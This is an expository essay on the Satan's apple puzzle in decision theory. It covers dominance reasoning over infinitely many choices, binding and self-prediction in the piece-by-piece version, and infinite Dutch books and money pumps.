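# Satan's apple: infinitely many choices and the case for binding oneself

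## The puzzle, and why Eve need not take every piece when she decides all at once

Satan's apple is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what she believes and wants. It comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), which *Mind* published in 2004. The paper also contains six related puzzles. In each, someone accepts a set of deals that look good one at a time, and does badly because she accepted them all. Satan's apple is the hardest of the seven to explain away, because Eve, who makes the choices, seems to make no mistake about any single piece of the apple.

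### The case and Satan's argument

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and numbered them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Eve may take whichever pieces she likes. She can stay in the Garden of Eden if she takes only finitely many, but has to leave if she takes infinitely many. Staying matters most to her, and after that she wants to eat as much of the apple as possible.

Satan advises her to think about one piece at a time. His argument about piece 1 goes like this:

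1. Of the other pieces, Eve will take either finitely many or infinitely many.
2. If she takes finitely many others, adding piece 1 keeps the total finite. She gets more apple and stays in the Garden.
3. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave whatever she does about piece 1. She may as well have the extra apple as a consolation.
4. So whatever she does with the other pieces, she does better to take piece 1 than to refuse it.
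5. So she ought to take piece 1.

The same reasoning works for piece 2 and every piece after it, so Eve takes them all and loses the Garden. She could have kept it by taking nothing.

The story has two versions. In the all-at-once version, Eve makes a single decision by choosing a profile, a complete list of which pieces she takes and which she refuses. In the piece-by-piece version, she decides about piece 1, then piece 2, and so on, faster and faster, so that she gets through all of them in an hour. A few standard ideas are enough to show that Satan's argument fails outright in the all-at-once version.

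### Utility, expected utility and dominance

An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is. A ticket with an even chance of 10 units or nothing has an expected utility of 5. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the general formula as

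EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

where the sum runs over all the possibilities w, u(w) is the utility of w, and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for the agent's confidence in w, given in some sense that she performs act a. Two schools fill the placeholder differently. Evidential decision theorists use her confidence in w conditional on her doing a, so they recommend the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Causal decision theorists use, roughly, her confidence that w would come about if she did a, so they recommend the act with the best expected effects. The two come apart when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Nothing like that happens in the all-at-once version, where Eve's choice of a profile settles what she eats and where she lives, and she knows it. Both schools rank her profiles in the same order.

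One option dominates another if it turns out better whatever else happens. If ticket A pays more than ticket B however the draw goes, a buyer can prefer A without knowing any probabilities. Step 4 of Satan's argument is also a dominance claim, but here "whatever else happens" means whatever Eve does with the other pieces. In the all-at-once version, those choices are part of her decision, whereas the ticket buyer has no control over the draw.

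### The payoffs, and the drop at the limit

Meacham assigns a value of 1/2^n to eating piece n and a value of −10 to expulsion. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth.

| Profile | Utility |
|---|---|
| No pieces | 0 |
| Piece 1 only | 0.5 |
| Pieces 1 to 3 | 0.875 |
| Pieces 1 to 10 | about 0.999 |
| The first N pieces | 1 − 1/2^N |
| Every piece | 1 − 10 = −9 |
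| Every piece except piece 1 | 0.5 − 10 = −9.5 |
| The even-numbered pieces only | 1/3 − 10, about −9.67 |

The arithmetic supports step 4 of Satan's argument. Adding piece 1 to any profile that lacks it raises the total by exactly half a unit. For example, the total for the even-numbered pieces rises from about −9.67 to about −9.17, and the total for pieces 2 and 3 rises from 0.375 to 0.875. One piece more or less cannot turn a finite collection into an infinite one, so adding piece 1 does not change whether Eve is expelled.

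The payoffs of the finite profiles rise towards 1 without reaching it. "Take the first N pieces" agrees with "take every piece" about the first N pieces, so as N grows the profiles converge to taking every piece, where the payoff drops to −9. The philosophers Bartha, Barker and Hájek call this discontinuity at infinity. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, states their condition formally: each strategy in a series A0, A1, A2, … is better than the one before, and the series converges to a strategy A, but the limit of the utilities is higher than the utility of A. In Eve's case, the limit of the utilities is 1 and the utility of taking every piece is −9, and the difference is the utility she loses by being expelled.

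Whether this is a real oddity in Eve's preferences depends on whether the outcomes converge or only the actions. In *Persons, Populations, and Value*, an Oxford thesis, Kowalczyk (2020) grants that the actions converge on taking the whole apple but doubts that the outcomes do. If Eve enjoys the Garden undisturbed after any finite number of pieces, but vanishes from it by magic after taking them all, the last outcome is different in kind from those leading up to it. Kowalczyk compares this with a story in which each piece Eve accepts also shortens her stay, from forever to half an hour, then to a quarter of an hour, and so on. There the outcomes do approach apple and exile, but an Eve who accepted those terms would be trading nearly all her time in the Garden for slivers of fruit, and Kowalczyk is willing to call her unreasonable. The original Eve loses no time in the Garden by taking finitely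 many pieces, so her preferences don't require any such trade.

### Where the argument fails

Arntzenius and colleagues accept Satan's argument through step 4. They reject the move to step 5, from "taking piece 1 dominates refusing it" to "Eve is rationally required to choose a profile that includes piece 1". They say the move is tempting because it is valid in every finite case, and people get their intuitions from finite cases.

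Their example is dressing for a party. You have to choose a whole outfit, with finitely many options for shoes, socks, trousers and the rest. Your green trousers are dominant, meaning that whatever else you wear, they go better with it than any other pair you own. In this case, you must choose an outfit that includes them. There are finitely many outfits, so at least one has the highest utility, and you are required to choose an outfit with the highest utility. Any outfit without the green trousers would improve if you swapped them in, so all the best outfits include them.

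The swapping step still works for Eve, since any profile with a piece missing improves when she adds that piece. But the opening step fails. With infinitely many profiles to choose from, there need not be one with the highest utility, and in fact there isn't. If there were a best profile, it would have to contain every piece, by the swapping step, but the only profile that contains every piece is worse than taking none. So Satan's reasoning proves that Eve has no best profile, and it gives her no reason to take every piece.

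The paper's own argument is a reductio. Suppose rationality always required people to choose their dominant options. Then it would require Eve to take every piece, which is absurd, because she has plenty of better choices, including taking nothing. So in infinite cases, rationality does not require people to choose their dominant options. This is the first of the paper's two main theses. It rejects only the inference from what is best for each part of a choice to what is best for the whole. It keeps the ordinary rule that a whole option which is certain to turn out better beats one which is certain to turn out worse. Eve relies on that rule when she rejects the whole apple in favour of none.

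### Choosing when nothing is best

That doesn't tell Eve which pieces to take, because she can see that whatever she picks, another choice would be better. Any profile with infinitely many pieces is worse than taking none, and any profile with finitely many is worse than the same profile with one more piece.

According to the paper, this is a general feature of choices with no best option. Suppose God offers to let you live for any finite number of years you name. If longer is always better but your utility has a ceiling it never reaches, no particular number is the right one to name. The advice to name a very large number is vague but still useful, because following it will bring you very close to the ceiling. Now suppose each extra year is worth as much as the last, so that there is no ceiling. Then even "very large" means nothing except relative to an arbitrary threshold. For this case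 the paper gives up on saying what is rational full stop and only ranks the options, so that asking for two years is better than asking for one, and asking for one is better than asking for none.

Eve's position is easier because there is only one apple. "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" suggests that she might take some very large finite number of pieces. Meacham turns such advice into a rule that applies when no act has the highest expected utility but there is a least upper bound. Any act whose expected utility is within some tiny margin of that bound is then permissible. If the margin is a thousandth of a unit, Eve satisfies the rule by taking the first ten pieces, which fall short of 1 by 1/1024. Meacham adopts the rule partly for convenience, to keep talking about what agents ought to do, and mentions only ranking the acts as the alternative.

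"Good enough" rules have limits of their own. Kowalczyk points out that an instruction to get, say, 80 per cent of the best possible result makes no sense unless goodness is measured on a scale with a real zero, as mass is and temperature in Celsius is not. The original story gives Eve only an order of priorities. The amount of apple is an obvious scale, but it takes Meacham's numbers to make "within a thousandth" a definite instruction. Kowalczyk also finds it plausible that some choices of this kind are rational dilemmas, in which no option is permissible. That verdict is bleaker than the original paper's, but it doesn't support taking the whole apple, since that option would be impermissible too.

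Rubio suggests some weaker norms that don't name a target. One is never to take the worst option. This excludes the whole apple if Eve's menu consists of "none", "one piece", "two pieces" and so on, plus "all". On the full menu of profiles it excludes nothing, because there is no worst profile: the utility of taking every piece from piece n onwards falls towards −10 as n grows but never reaches it. Another of Rubio's norms is that any option dominated by an impermissible option is also impermissible. So if Eve may not take every piece, she may not choose any other profile with infinitely many pieces either, since they all bring expulsion with less apple. Neither norm determines where she should stop among the finite profiles.

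Eve's inevitable shortfall does not seem to count against her, since it would be odd to call someone irrational for a loss that no choice could have avoided. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, notes that anyone who faces infinitely many alternatives, each worse than some other, may have to forgo a sure benefit whatever she does. A separate, psychological question is what would make a person name one number rather than another. "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" treats this as a familiar question, like that of an ass between two equally attractive bales of hay, which goes to one of them and does not starve.

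### Two easier puzzles

Two other puzzles in the paper resemble Eve's, and comparing them with hers shows what is special about it. In "Trumped", Donald is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He accepts. As that day ends, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. Donald accepts this offer and every later one like it, so he spends eternity in Hell, accumulating days in Heaven that he never uses.

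In "Rouble trouble" Donald pays a million dollars to receive a series of offers. At 12:00 the Bank of Russia gives him roubles numbered 1 to 10 on condition that he burns number 1. At 12:30 it gives him ten more, and he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds, which is number 2. The offers come faster and faster towards 1:00. His pile grows by nine roubles each time, but at 1:00 he has nothing, because he burned each rouble at some point before then.

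According to the paper, Donald makes a plain mistake by judging each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. The first ten roubles are a gain of nine if he stops there. If he will accept infinitely many later offers, they are no gain, since he ends up with ashes either way. The reasoning in "Trumped" has the same flaw, and the story also leaves out facts Donald would need, such as whether God makes another offer after a refusal.

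Telling Eve to think about the rest of the apple cannot correct her, because Satan's argument already covers every possible combination of her other choices. In each one, she does better by taking piece 1 than by leaving it.

### Whether to exclude infinite cases

The economist John Quiggin (2004), discussing the Satan's apple paper in *Paradoxes and infinity*, argues that the trouble lies with the infinite apple and that decision theory need not deal with it. He holds that whenever a result is true for every finite n and strictly reversed in the infinite case, "the problem in question has been posed incorrectly", because we are finite creatures in a finite universe and use infinite sets only because they are handier than very large finite bounds. Eve's case fits this description, since taking the first N pieces beats taking none for every N, but taking all of them is worse than taking none.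 Quiggin therefore rejects the paper's practical lessons, except perhaps for people who have dealings with supernatural beings.

There is some truth in this, because the puzzle disappears if we try to build it as the limit of finite ones. No finite game has both the penalty and the dominance. Suppose Satan cuts the apple into N pieces and penalizes Eve only if she takes all N. Then step 4 is false, because if she already has the other N − 1 pieces, she loses the Garden by taking the last one. Her best profile is to take every piece but the smallest. If the finite games carry no penalty, she should eat the whole apple.

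Yudkowsky (2008), in *Trust in Bayes*, starts from a similar suspicion, that apparent paradoxes of decision theory usually come from assuming an infinity that nobody has constructed as the limit of finite calculations. But he doesn't rule out infinite games. He discusses an infinite series of bets, and allows that the universe might be unbounded and that a rational agent might have to play such games. He concludes that if the payoff of the infinite game is not the limit of the finite payoffs, the right decision in the infinite game need not be the limit of the right finite decisions. He also agrees that dominance among the parts shows nothing about the best plan when there is no best plan.

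Arntzenius and colleagues call exclusion a "craven line of retreat" and keep it only as a possible last resort. They don't want to narrow decision theory with bans that seem ad hoc, and they want a solution that reflects what the puzzles have in common. The bans they list also fit the problem poorly. Requiring utilities to be bounded would not exclude Satan's apple, since on Meacham's numbers Eve's utilities all lie between −10 and 1. Of the listed bans, only one on infinitely many options would exclude it, and that ban would exclude many other cases too. A commenter on Quiggin's post, signing as Anarch, objected that some of these paradoxes need no completed infinity, only a quantity that can take any finite size. This objection doesn't apply to Satan's apple, where the penalty depends on Eve actually taking infinitely many pieces, but it does apply to the lifespan example, where every option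 is a finite number of years. Someone who bans infinitely many options has to call that choice meaningless too, whereas Arntzenius and colleagues can deal with both cases without a ban, as long as Eve decides all at once.

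## Deciding piece by piece: binding, influence and self-prediction

In the piece-by-piece version, Eve's profile is whatever her separate decisions add up to by the end of the hour, and she never chooses it as a whole. She has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, because her choices together serve her concerns badly, although each one seems well suited to them.

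Arntzenius and colleagues think that what Eve should do depends on two facts the story leaves out. One is whether she can bind herself, or irrevocably fix her future choices. The other is how she expects her decision about one piece to influence her decisions about later ones. They fill in these facts in three ways and reach a different verdict each time.

### If Eve can bind herself

Suppose Eve can irrevocably commit herself at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others. Then, when Satan offers piece 1, she can take it, refuse it, or bind herself to any sequence of later choices. This puts her back in the all-at-once version, where no plan is best but she can pick a very good one and stay in the Garden.

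Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding". In the first, Eve has extra options. At each point she can choose, besides the ordinary acts, one further act for every possible strategy, which takes her straight to the outcome that strategy would have produced. In the second, she has extra willpower, so she faces only the ordinary choices but always carries out her plans. Meacham argues that only extra options help a person who follows standard decision theory. Such a person would carry out a plan that agrees with the theory at every step even without extra willpower, and can't carry out a plan that departs from the theory somewhere and still follow the theory.

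The extra options help Eve only if she uses them in time. If Satan offers her the chance to bind herself at every piece, she loses nothing by taking piece 1 now and binding herself at piece 2, provided she does bind herself then. The same is true at every later piece, so if she always means to bind herself at the next one, she ends up taking the whole apple.

### If her choice now shapes her later ones

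Now suppose that Eve cannot bind herself, so she can revise any plan whenever Satan offers another piece, and that she is confident that taking piece 1 would cause her to take all the rest and refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest. She is then in effect choosing between the whole apple, worth −9 on Meacham's numbers, and none of it, worth 0, so she ought to refuse piece 1. Refusing is also right under causal decision theory, because taking the first piece would cause her to take the others.

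If Eve decides piece by piece, Satan's argument is missing a premise. He compares taking piece 1 with refusing it while holding her later choices fixed, but this comparison is right only if she would make the same later choices either way.

The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that refusing piece 1 saves Eve only if the causal link is extremely robust. Suppose that after refusing it she still has a 0.0000001 chance of taking each later piece, and that these chances are independent. The chance that she takes none of the next k pieces is 0.9999999 to the power k. This is about a half for the next seven million pieces, less than one in 20,000 for the next hundred million, and approaches zero as k grows. So, however far she has got, the chance that she will take another piece is 1, and the chance that she takes infinitely many is also 1. She then loses the Garden,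 and the pieces she has taken most likely add up to an amount of apple too small to see.

The same goes for binding. A vow with a tiny, constant and independent chance of failing at each piece is no use to Eve, because a constant chance, however small, adds up to infinity over infinitely many pieces. The chances of failure need to add up to a finite total. If they started at 0.0000001 and halved with each piece, they would add up to 0.0000002, and she would almost certainly never slip.

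### The no-influence case

In the third case Eve cannot bind herself, and at every piece she is sure that her present choice does not influence her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in this no-influence case rationality requires her to take every piece, and so to eject herself from the Garden. Their argument has four premises:

1. Since Eve is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, she may treat the later ones as fixed.
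2. With her other choices fixed, taking a piece dominates refusing it.
3. A plan that she can revoke gives her no reason to refuse a piece.
4. No norm of rationality applies only to whole sequences of choices, so if each of her choices is rational, she is beyond criticism.

Dominance reasoning failed in the all-at-once version because no profile was best. When Eve decides piece by piece, she has only two options at a time, and taking the piece is better. On Meacham's numbers, taking piece n adds 1/2^n to her expected utility whatever she believes about her other choices, because it doesn't change her chance of expulsion.

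A natural objection is that the later choices are Eve's own, so she shouldn't treat them as outside her control. To make their conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite line of advisors. The first decides about piece 1, the second about piece 2, and so on. They decide simultaneously, in separate cubicles, and each cares only about Eve's interests. Advisor 37 is certain that his choice won't influence anyone else's. We can even imagine that all the others have already chosen. He should advise taking piece 37, and every other advisor should reason the same way about his own piece. They all want Eve to stay in the Garden, but the incentives leave them no rational way to coordinate on keeping her there.

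Unlike the advisors, Eve remembers what she has taken and can make resolutions. But it is hard to see how memory would help her. After any number of pieces, she knows that she has taken finitely many, and this will still be true if she takes one more.

Resolutions look more promising, but they leave Eve free to go back on her word. If she declares at the start that she will take the first million pieces and then stop, she still has a reason to take the million-and-first when Satan offers it. It would gain her only 1/2^1,000,001 of a unit, but she has no reason to refuse, since one more piece won't get her expelled.

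Kowalczyk argues that at each point Eve should consider every outcome she can still reach, and act on a plan that leads to one worth choosing. Kowalczyk calls such an agent "naïve", in contrast with a "myopic" agent who judges each offer in isolation. This is better advice than the myopic approach, but Eve can still abandon her plan. After a million pieces, she can still choose to take one more and then stop. That is better than stopping now, and a plan of the same form will be available after the next piece too. To keep Eve to her original plan, we need a rule that rejects the third premise, as resolute choice and cohesive decision theory do.

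Another way to resist is to doubt that maximizing at each step is the right policy for infinite sequences. Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, proposes conditions under which it is. Each time, the agent chooses among finitely many bets fixed in advance; the bets depend on events independent of everything earlier and later; each bet has a well-defined utility; and the overall outcome is the sum of the individual outcomes. Satan's apple fails the last condition, because the expulsion is not part of the outcome of any single piece. So one can accept Pruss's principle and still reject the verdict on Eve. However, the principle gives no reason to refuse a piece, and Pruss admits that it is complex enough to seem ad hoc.

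The standard example of someone who needs binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to distort his values. Eve always values the Garden more than the apple and, if the argument is sound, reasons correctly about every piece, yet she still needs binding. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore say that rational people should welcome the ability to bind themselves, but that lacking this ability does not make them irrational. Meacham's Binding Principle generalizes this defence.

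### Fred, and norms for whole sequences

The fourth premise is the most contentious, and Arntzenius and colleagues test it with a different story. Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions. If he says "1" infinitely often, he wins a big prize, and otherwise he wins nothing. He cannot bind himself, and on each occasion he is certain that his answer won't influence his later ones. No single answer affects whether he says "1" infinitely often, so he is indifferent every time. He says "0" every time and wins nothing.

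Fred seems to have acted foolishly, since he could have won by saying "1" every time, without giving anything up. Yet no single answer was a mistake, so it may seem that his sequence of answers was irrational although none of the answers was.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that the case is underdescribed. Even if Fred can't bind himself, he may be able to form an intention, at the start, to say "1" on every occasion, and this may make him more likely to say it infinitely often. If he has this ability and doesn't use it, that failure is irrational and occurs at a particular time. If he lacks the ability, or forms the intention and has bad luck, he has made no irrational decision.

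This answer works better for Fred than it would for Eve. Fred gives nothing up by keeping to his intention, because he is indifferent on each occasion, whereas Eve has to turn down something she wants to keep her resolution to stop. By Dreier's arithmetic, if Fred's intention gave him even an independent chance of 0.0000001 of saying "1" each time, he would be certain to say it infinitely often and win. The same chance of taking each piece would ruin Eve. A Fred without even that slight tendency would be strange, and intuitions about the story may really be about a more ordinary man who could easily have done better.

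Others accept irreducibly global norms, which allow them to say that Fred's sequence of choices may be irrational even though no individual choice is. Arntzenius and colleagues report this view and cite Robert Stalnaker, who gives a similar analysis of a game in which a player has imperfect recall. Andreou discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's related view about pursuing ends over time, that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it.

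According to the opposing view, called "time-slice rationality", every fundamental requirement of rationality concerns how things ought to be at a single time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* finds compelling reasons on both sides. Someone who trades a banana for an apple and then trades back seems to have gone wrong over time, and it isn't obvious which requirement he broke at either moment.

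Arntzenius and colleagues object to global norms because such norms would have no motivational force. People face individual decisions at particular times. If Eve is considering piece 37, a norm against taking infinitely many pieces gives her no reason to take or refuse it, since neither choice would by itself violate the norm. This is a good reason to doubt that a global norm could guide her, but a weaker reason to deny that someone looking back over the hour could use one to assess her.

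### What evidential decision theory tells her

The argument so far relies on causal decision theory. An evidential decision theorist also treats each of Eve's choices as evidence about her others, and the literature gives three accounts of what Eve should do on this view.

Arntzenius and colleagues consider the case of advisor 37. If he believes he resembles the other advisors, refusing his piece can make him more confident that they refuse theirs, though it has no effect on them. An evidential decision theorist counts that added confidence as a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, do not.

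Meacham says that evidential decision theory, like causal decision theory, leads Eve to take every piece. But he gets this result by stipulating that Eve treats taking one piece as no evidence about whether she will take others, so she has only the extra apple to consider.

In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales argues that, on a natural reading of the story, evidential decision theory does not recommend taking each piece. Eve is one person facing the same kind of choice repeatedly, so taking one piece is strong evidence that she will take others. Bales grants that a more contrived reading would restore Meacham's result, but adds that our intuitions about such a case may be unreliable.

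The three accounts are compatible because they attribute different beliefs to Eve. On Meacham's numbers, expulsion is ten times as bad as the whole apple is good, so under evidential decision theory she should refuse piece 1 if her credence in being expelled is more than 0.1 higher given that she takes it than given that she refuses it. The threshold falls as the pieces get smaller. From piece 21 onwards, the rest of the apple is worth less than a millionth of the whole, and a difference of one in ten million is enough. But after twenty choices Eve may already know what sort of person she is, and she may learn very little more from the next one. Bales's reading of the story is more natural, but it doesn't guarantee that she will stop in time.

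### When Eve predicts herself

In the no-influence case, a causal decision theorist can ignore Eve's predictions about her later choices. Those predictions matter in a simplified version of the puzzle, which Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) use in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* to model an Eve who predicts her own choices. In this version, the offers end once Eve refuses a piece, and Satan punishes her only if she takes every piece. She can therefore guarantee that she stays in the Garden by refusing, but if she takes a piece, she runs whatever risk there is that she will go on to take all the others.

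Eve can estimate that risk from her own record. Suppose she starts with a credence of one in a million that she will take every piece. Suppose also that, if she is going to stop somewhere, she has an even chance of stopping at each offer. Each piece she takes is then evidence that she isn't going to stop, and after twenty pieces her credence that she will take them all would be about a half. But with Meacham's payoffs, she would take only eight pieces and refuse the ninth, because by then the risk would outweigh the value of all the remaining apple.

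Eve has a problem if she foresees this outcome. If she knows that she will refuse the ninth piece, she should have no credence that she will take every piece. The risk that made her refuse then disappears, and the ninth piece looks safe again.

To deal with this, Bartha, Barker and Hájek let Eve revise her predictions as she deliberates. Let q_n be her credence that she would take piece n if she had taken all the earlier ones. Her credence that she will take every piece, given that she takes piece 1, is then q_2 × q_3 × q_4 and so on for ever. Two sets of predictions can look much alike and give very different results:

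| Eve's credence | q_n = 1 − 1/(n+1) | q_n = 1 − 1/(n+1)² |
|---|---|---|
| that she takes piece 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| that she takes piece 2, given piece 1 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| that she takes piece 9, given the first eight | 9/10 | 99/100 |
| that she takes every piece, given piece 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

With the predictions in the middle column, the chance of getting from piece 1 to piece N without stopping is 2/(N+1), which shrinks to zero as N grows, so Eve is sure to stop somewhere and taking piece 1 looks safe. With the predictions in the right-hand column, that chance approaches 2/3. Taking piece 1 then has an expected utility below −5 on Meacham's numbers, and refusing it has a utility of 0, so she should refuse. As in Dreier's example, the difference comes from the sum of the chances of stopping, 1 − q_n, which is infinite in the first case and about 0.64 in the second.

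Eve's calculations give her a reason to change her predictions. She raises q_n if taking piece n looks better than refusing it, lowers q_n if it looks worse, and then calculates again. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed this kind of model, and *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) defines an equilibrium in it as a state that further deliberation does not change.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek prove that in every equilibrium each q_n is either 0 or 1. If the chances of stopping add up to infinity, Eve is sure to stop eventually, so taking looks better at every piece and any q_n between 0 and 1 rises. If the total is finite, then far enough along the sequence she is nearly certain to take every remaining piece, so refusing looks better there and any q_n between 0 and 1 falls. In the second case, an equilibrium must therefore have q_n = 1 from some piece onwards. Any earlier q_n between 0 and 1 would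 then also rise or fall, because everything after it is already certain.

So Eve cannot finish deliberating while she is still undecided about any piece. The theorem doesn't determine what she decides, because every assignment of 0s and 1s is an equilibrium. In one she refuses piece 1, in another she stops after eight pieces, and in another she takes the whole apple. Taking the whole apple is an equilibrium only because the updating rule never changes a prediction of 0 or 1, even when the expected utilities favour the opposite choice.

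Some of these equilibria do give Eve a reason to stop. Suppose she is certain that she will take the first eight pieces, and that if she took the ninth she would take all the rest. She then has an excellent reason to refuse the ninth, and she can safely take the first eight because she knows she will refuse it. She stays in the Garden without binding herself, by treating the ninth piece as a point of no return. The weakness is her belief that taking the ninth would lead her to take all the rest. If she did take it and still expected to take all the others, her expected utilities would favour refusing the tenth.

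In the simplified version, no set of 0s and 1s lets Eve consistently predict that she would do the rational thing at every piece she might reach. If infinitely many of her predictions are 0, then whichever piece she reaches, she is sure to stop at a later one, so she ought to take every piece, including those she predicts she will refuse. If only finitely many are 0, then after the last of them she predicts that she will take every remaining piece, and she ought to refuse.

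This does not refute the no-influence argument, because in the simplified version a refusal prevents Eve from taking any later piece, so her present choice affects what she takes later. In the original story, Satan keeps making offers after a refusal. If Eve is sure that her choices don't influence one another, then according to causal decision theory piece n adds 1/2^n, whatever the values of the q_n. Bales notes that Bartha, Barker and Hájek leave it unclear whether their discussion applies to every version of the puzzle.

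## Whether Eve's foreseeable ruin counts against her decision theory

Suppose the no-influence argument is sound, and causal decision theory requires Eve to take each piece when it is offered. She can foresee that she will lose the Garden, and she knows that she would keep it if she refused every piece. Philosophers usually treat a foreseeable, avoidable loss as a sign that something is wrong with the person's beliefs, preferences or decision theory.

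### From a sure loss to irrationality

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though the person who accepts them regards each one as favourable. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it won't. A ticket that pays $10 if it rains is worth $6 to her, and so is a ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both at $5.50 each, collects $11, and pays out $10 whatever the weather. The sure loss shows that she has made a mistake, since her two levels of confidence should add up to 100 per cent.

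A money pump does the same with preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a new professor with a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. He would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant professor, because he gains prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

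Gustafsson adds that the victim must know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more need not be irrational. Eve meets this condition. Satan's apple is not quite a money pump, because the expelled Eve at least has an apple, but it is easy to turn into one. Satan could pay her 1/2^n dollars for accepting token n and collect $10 at the end if she holds infinitely many tokens. She is better off accepting each token, whatever she does about the others. But if she accepts them all, she receives $1 and pays $10, a $9 loss she could have avoided by refusing them all.

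So Eve seems to be as badly placed as the professor, but it is hard to say where she goes wrong. Gustafsson assumes that if someone with acceptable beliefs and preferences makes an irrational sequence of choices, at least one of the choices is irrational. Anyone who accepts this and wants to call Eve irrational has to find a fault in her beliefs, her preferences, or her choice about some particular piece.

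### Favourable bets that add up to a loss

Arntzenius and colleagues think the usual inference fails when the number of deals is infinite. In their view, the best argument for it is that someone who judges each bet in a Dutch book favourable has conflicting judgments. She is committed to judging the whole book favourable, but she can also deduce that it loses money.

The argument relies on what Arntzenius and colleagues call the Bet Agglomeration Principle, which says that if you judge each bet in a package favourable, you are committed to judging the package favourable. A favourable bet here is one that increases your expected gain whatever other bets in the package you accept. The Deal Agglomeration Principle says the same about deals that involve no chance, and Satan's apple is a counterexample to it. Taking each piece is a favourable deal in this sense, but taking the whole apple is a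 terrible one. Since infinitely many favourable deals can make a bad package, they see no reason to assume that infinitely many favourable bets cannot.

Their puzzle "Trouble in St. Petersburg", which they take from the philosopher Vann McGee, shows it happening with bets. Ivan proposes to toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and he offers Bill Gates an infinite series of bets on when it will. Each bet names two results and is void if neither comes up.

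| Bet | Bill loses | Bill wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if it never lands tails | $3 if it first lands tails on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if it first lands tails on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if it first lands tails on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if it first lands tails on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Each possible loss is $2 more than twice the one before, and each possible win is $3 more than twice the one before. From bet 2 onwards, Bill is twice as likely to lose as to win, but he stands to win more than twice what he stands to lose, so every bet has a positive expected value. He takes them all and loses $1 overall however the coin lands, so Ivan asks for the dollar without tossing it. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 3, Bill wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4. If tails never comes up, he loses $1 on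 bet 1.

The expected gains of the separate bets add up to $2, but taking all of them guarantees a loss of $1. Suppose Bill takes only the first ten bets. His expected gain is just under $2, but he has a 511 in 512 chance of losing a dollar. The expected gain is positive because he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069 on bet 10, which he keeps because he has no bet 11 to cancel it. With each extra bet this prize gets bigger and less likely. If he takes infinitely many, there is no last bet, and a loss cancels every win. The first N bets are worth 2 − 1/2^N dollars on average, so their value rises towards a ceiling as N grows, then drops when the number of bets is infinite, just as Eve's does.

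One standard response requires a rational person's utilities to be bounded, so that Bill can't value ever larger prizes in proportion to their size. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that the problem remains even with bounded utilities. They divide each bet into as many small bets as there are dollars to lose on it, and offer each small bet to a different person. Each person then risks $1 to win more than $2, at odds that make the bet a good one even with bounded utilities, and Ivan still makes his certain dollar. They attribute the problem to the arithmetic of infinite sums, where the sum of the expectations need not equal the expectation of the sum.

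Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that a perfectly rational person can be vulnerable to an infinite Dutch book. Philosophers have used infinite Dutch books to argue that utilities must be bounded and that probabilities must be countably additive, which means that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. If Arntzenius and colleagues are right, these requirements need some other support.

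The all-at-once version shows that Eve can like every piece and hate the whole without being inconsistent, and to that extent this defence of her judgments seems right to me. But when she chooses piece by piece, she also has a practical problem, because she ends up with the whole package even though she judges it correctly.

### A cycle that closes only at infinity

Bartha, Barker and Hájek ask what could be wrong with Eve's preferences, and identify a property they call transfinite intransitivity. Her preferences aren't circular like the professor's, since each profile has a utility and she prefers whichever has more. But a series of options, each better than the one before, converges to an option worse than all of them. Eve prefers piece 1 alone to the whole apple, pieces 1 and 2 to piece 1 alone, pieces 1 to 3 to that, and so on. This series converges to the whole apple, so she can improve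 her position at every step and still end up where she started.

Satan could charge for this, as the dean did. Suppose Eve starts with the whole apple and is about to be exiled. Satan offers to swap it for piece 1 alone, then to swap that for pieces 1 and 2, and so on for every piece, charging half of what each swap is worth to her. On Meacham's numbers, the first swap raises her utility from −9 to 0.5, so she pays 4.75. The later fees of 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on add up to 1/4. No swap takes back a piece that an earlier swap gave her, so she ends up with the whole apple again, having paid 5 units.

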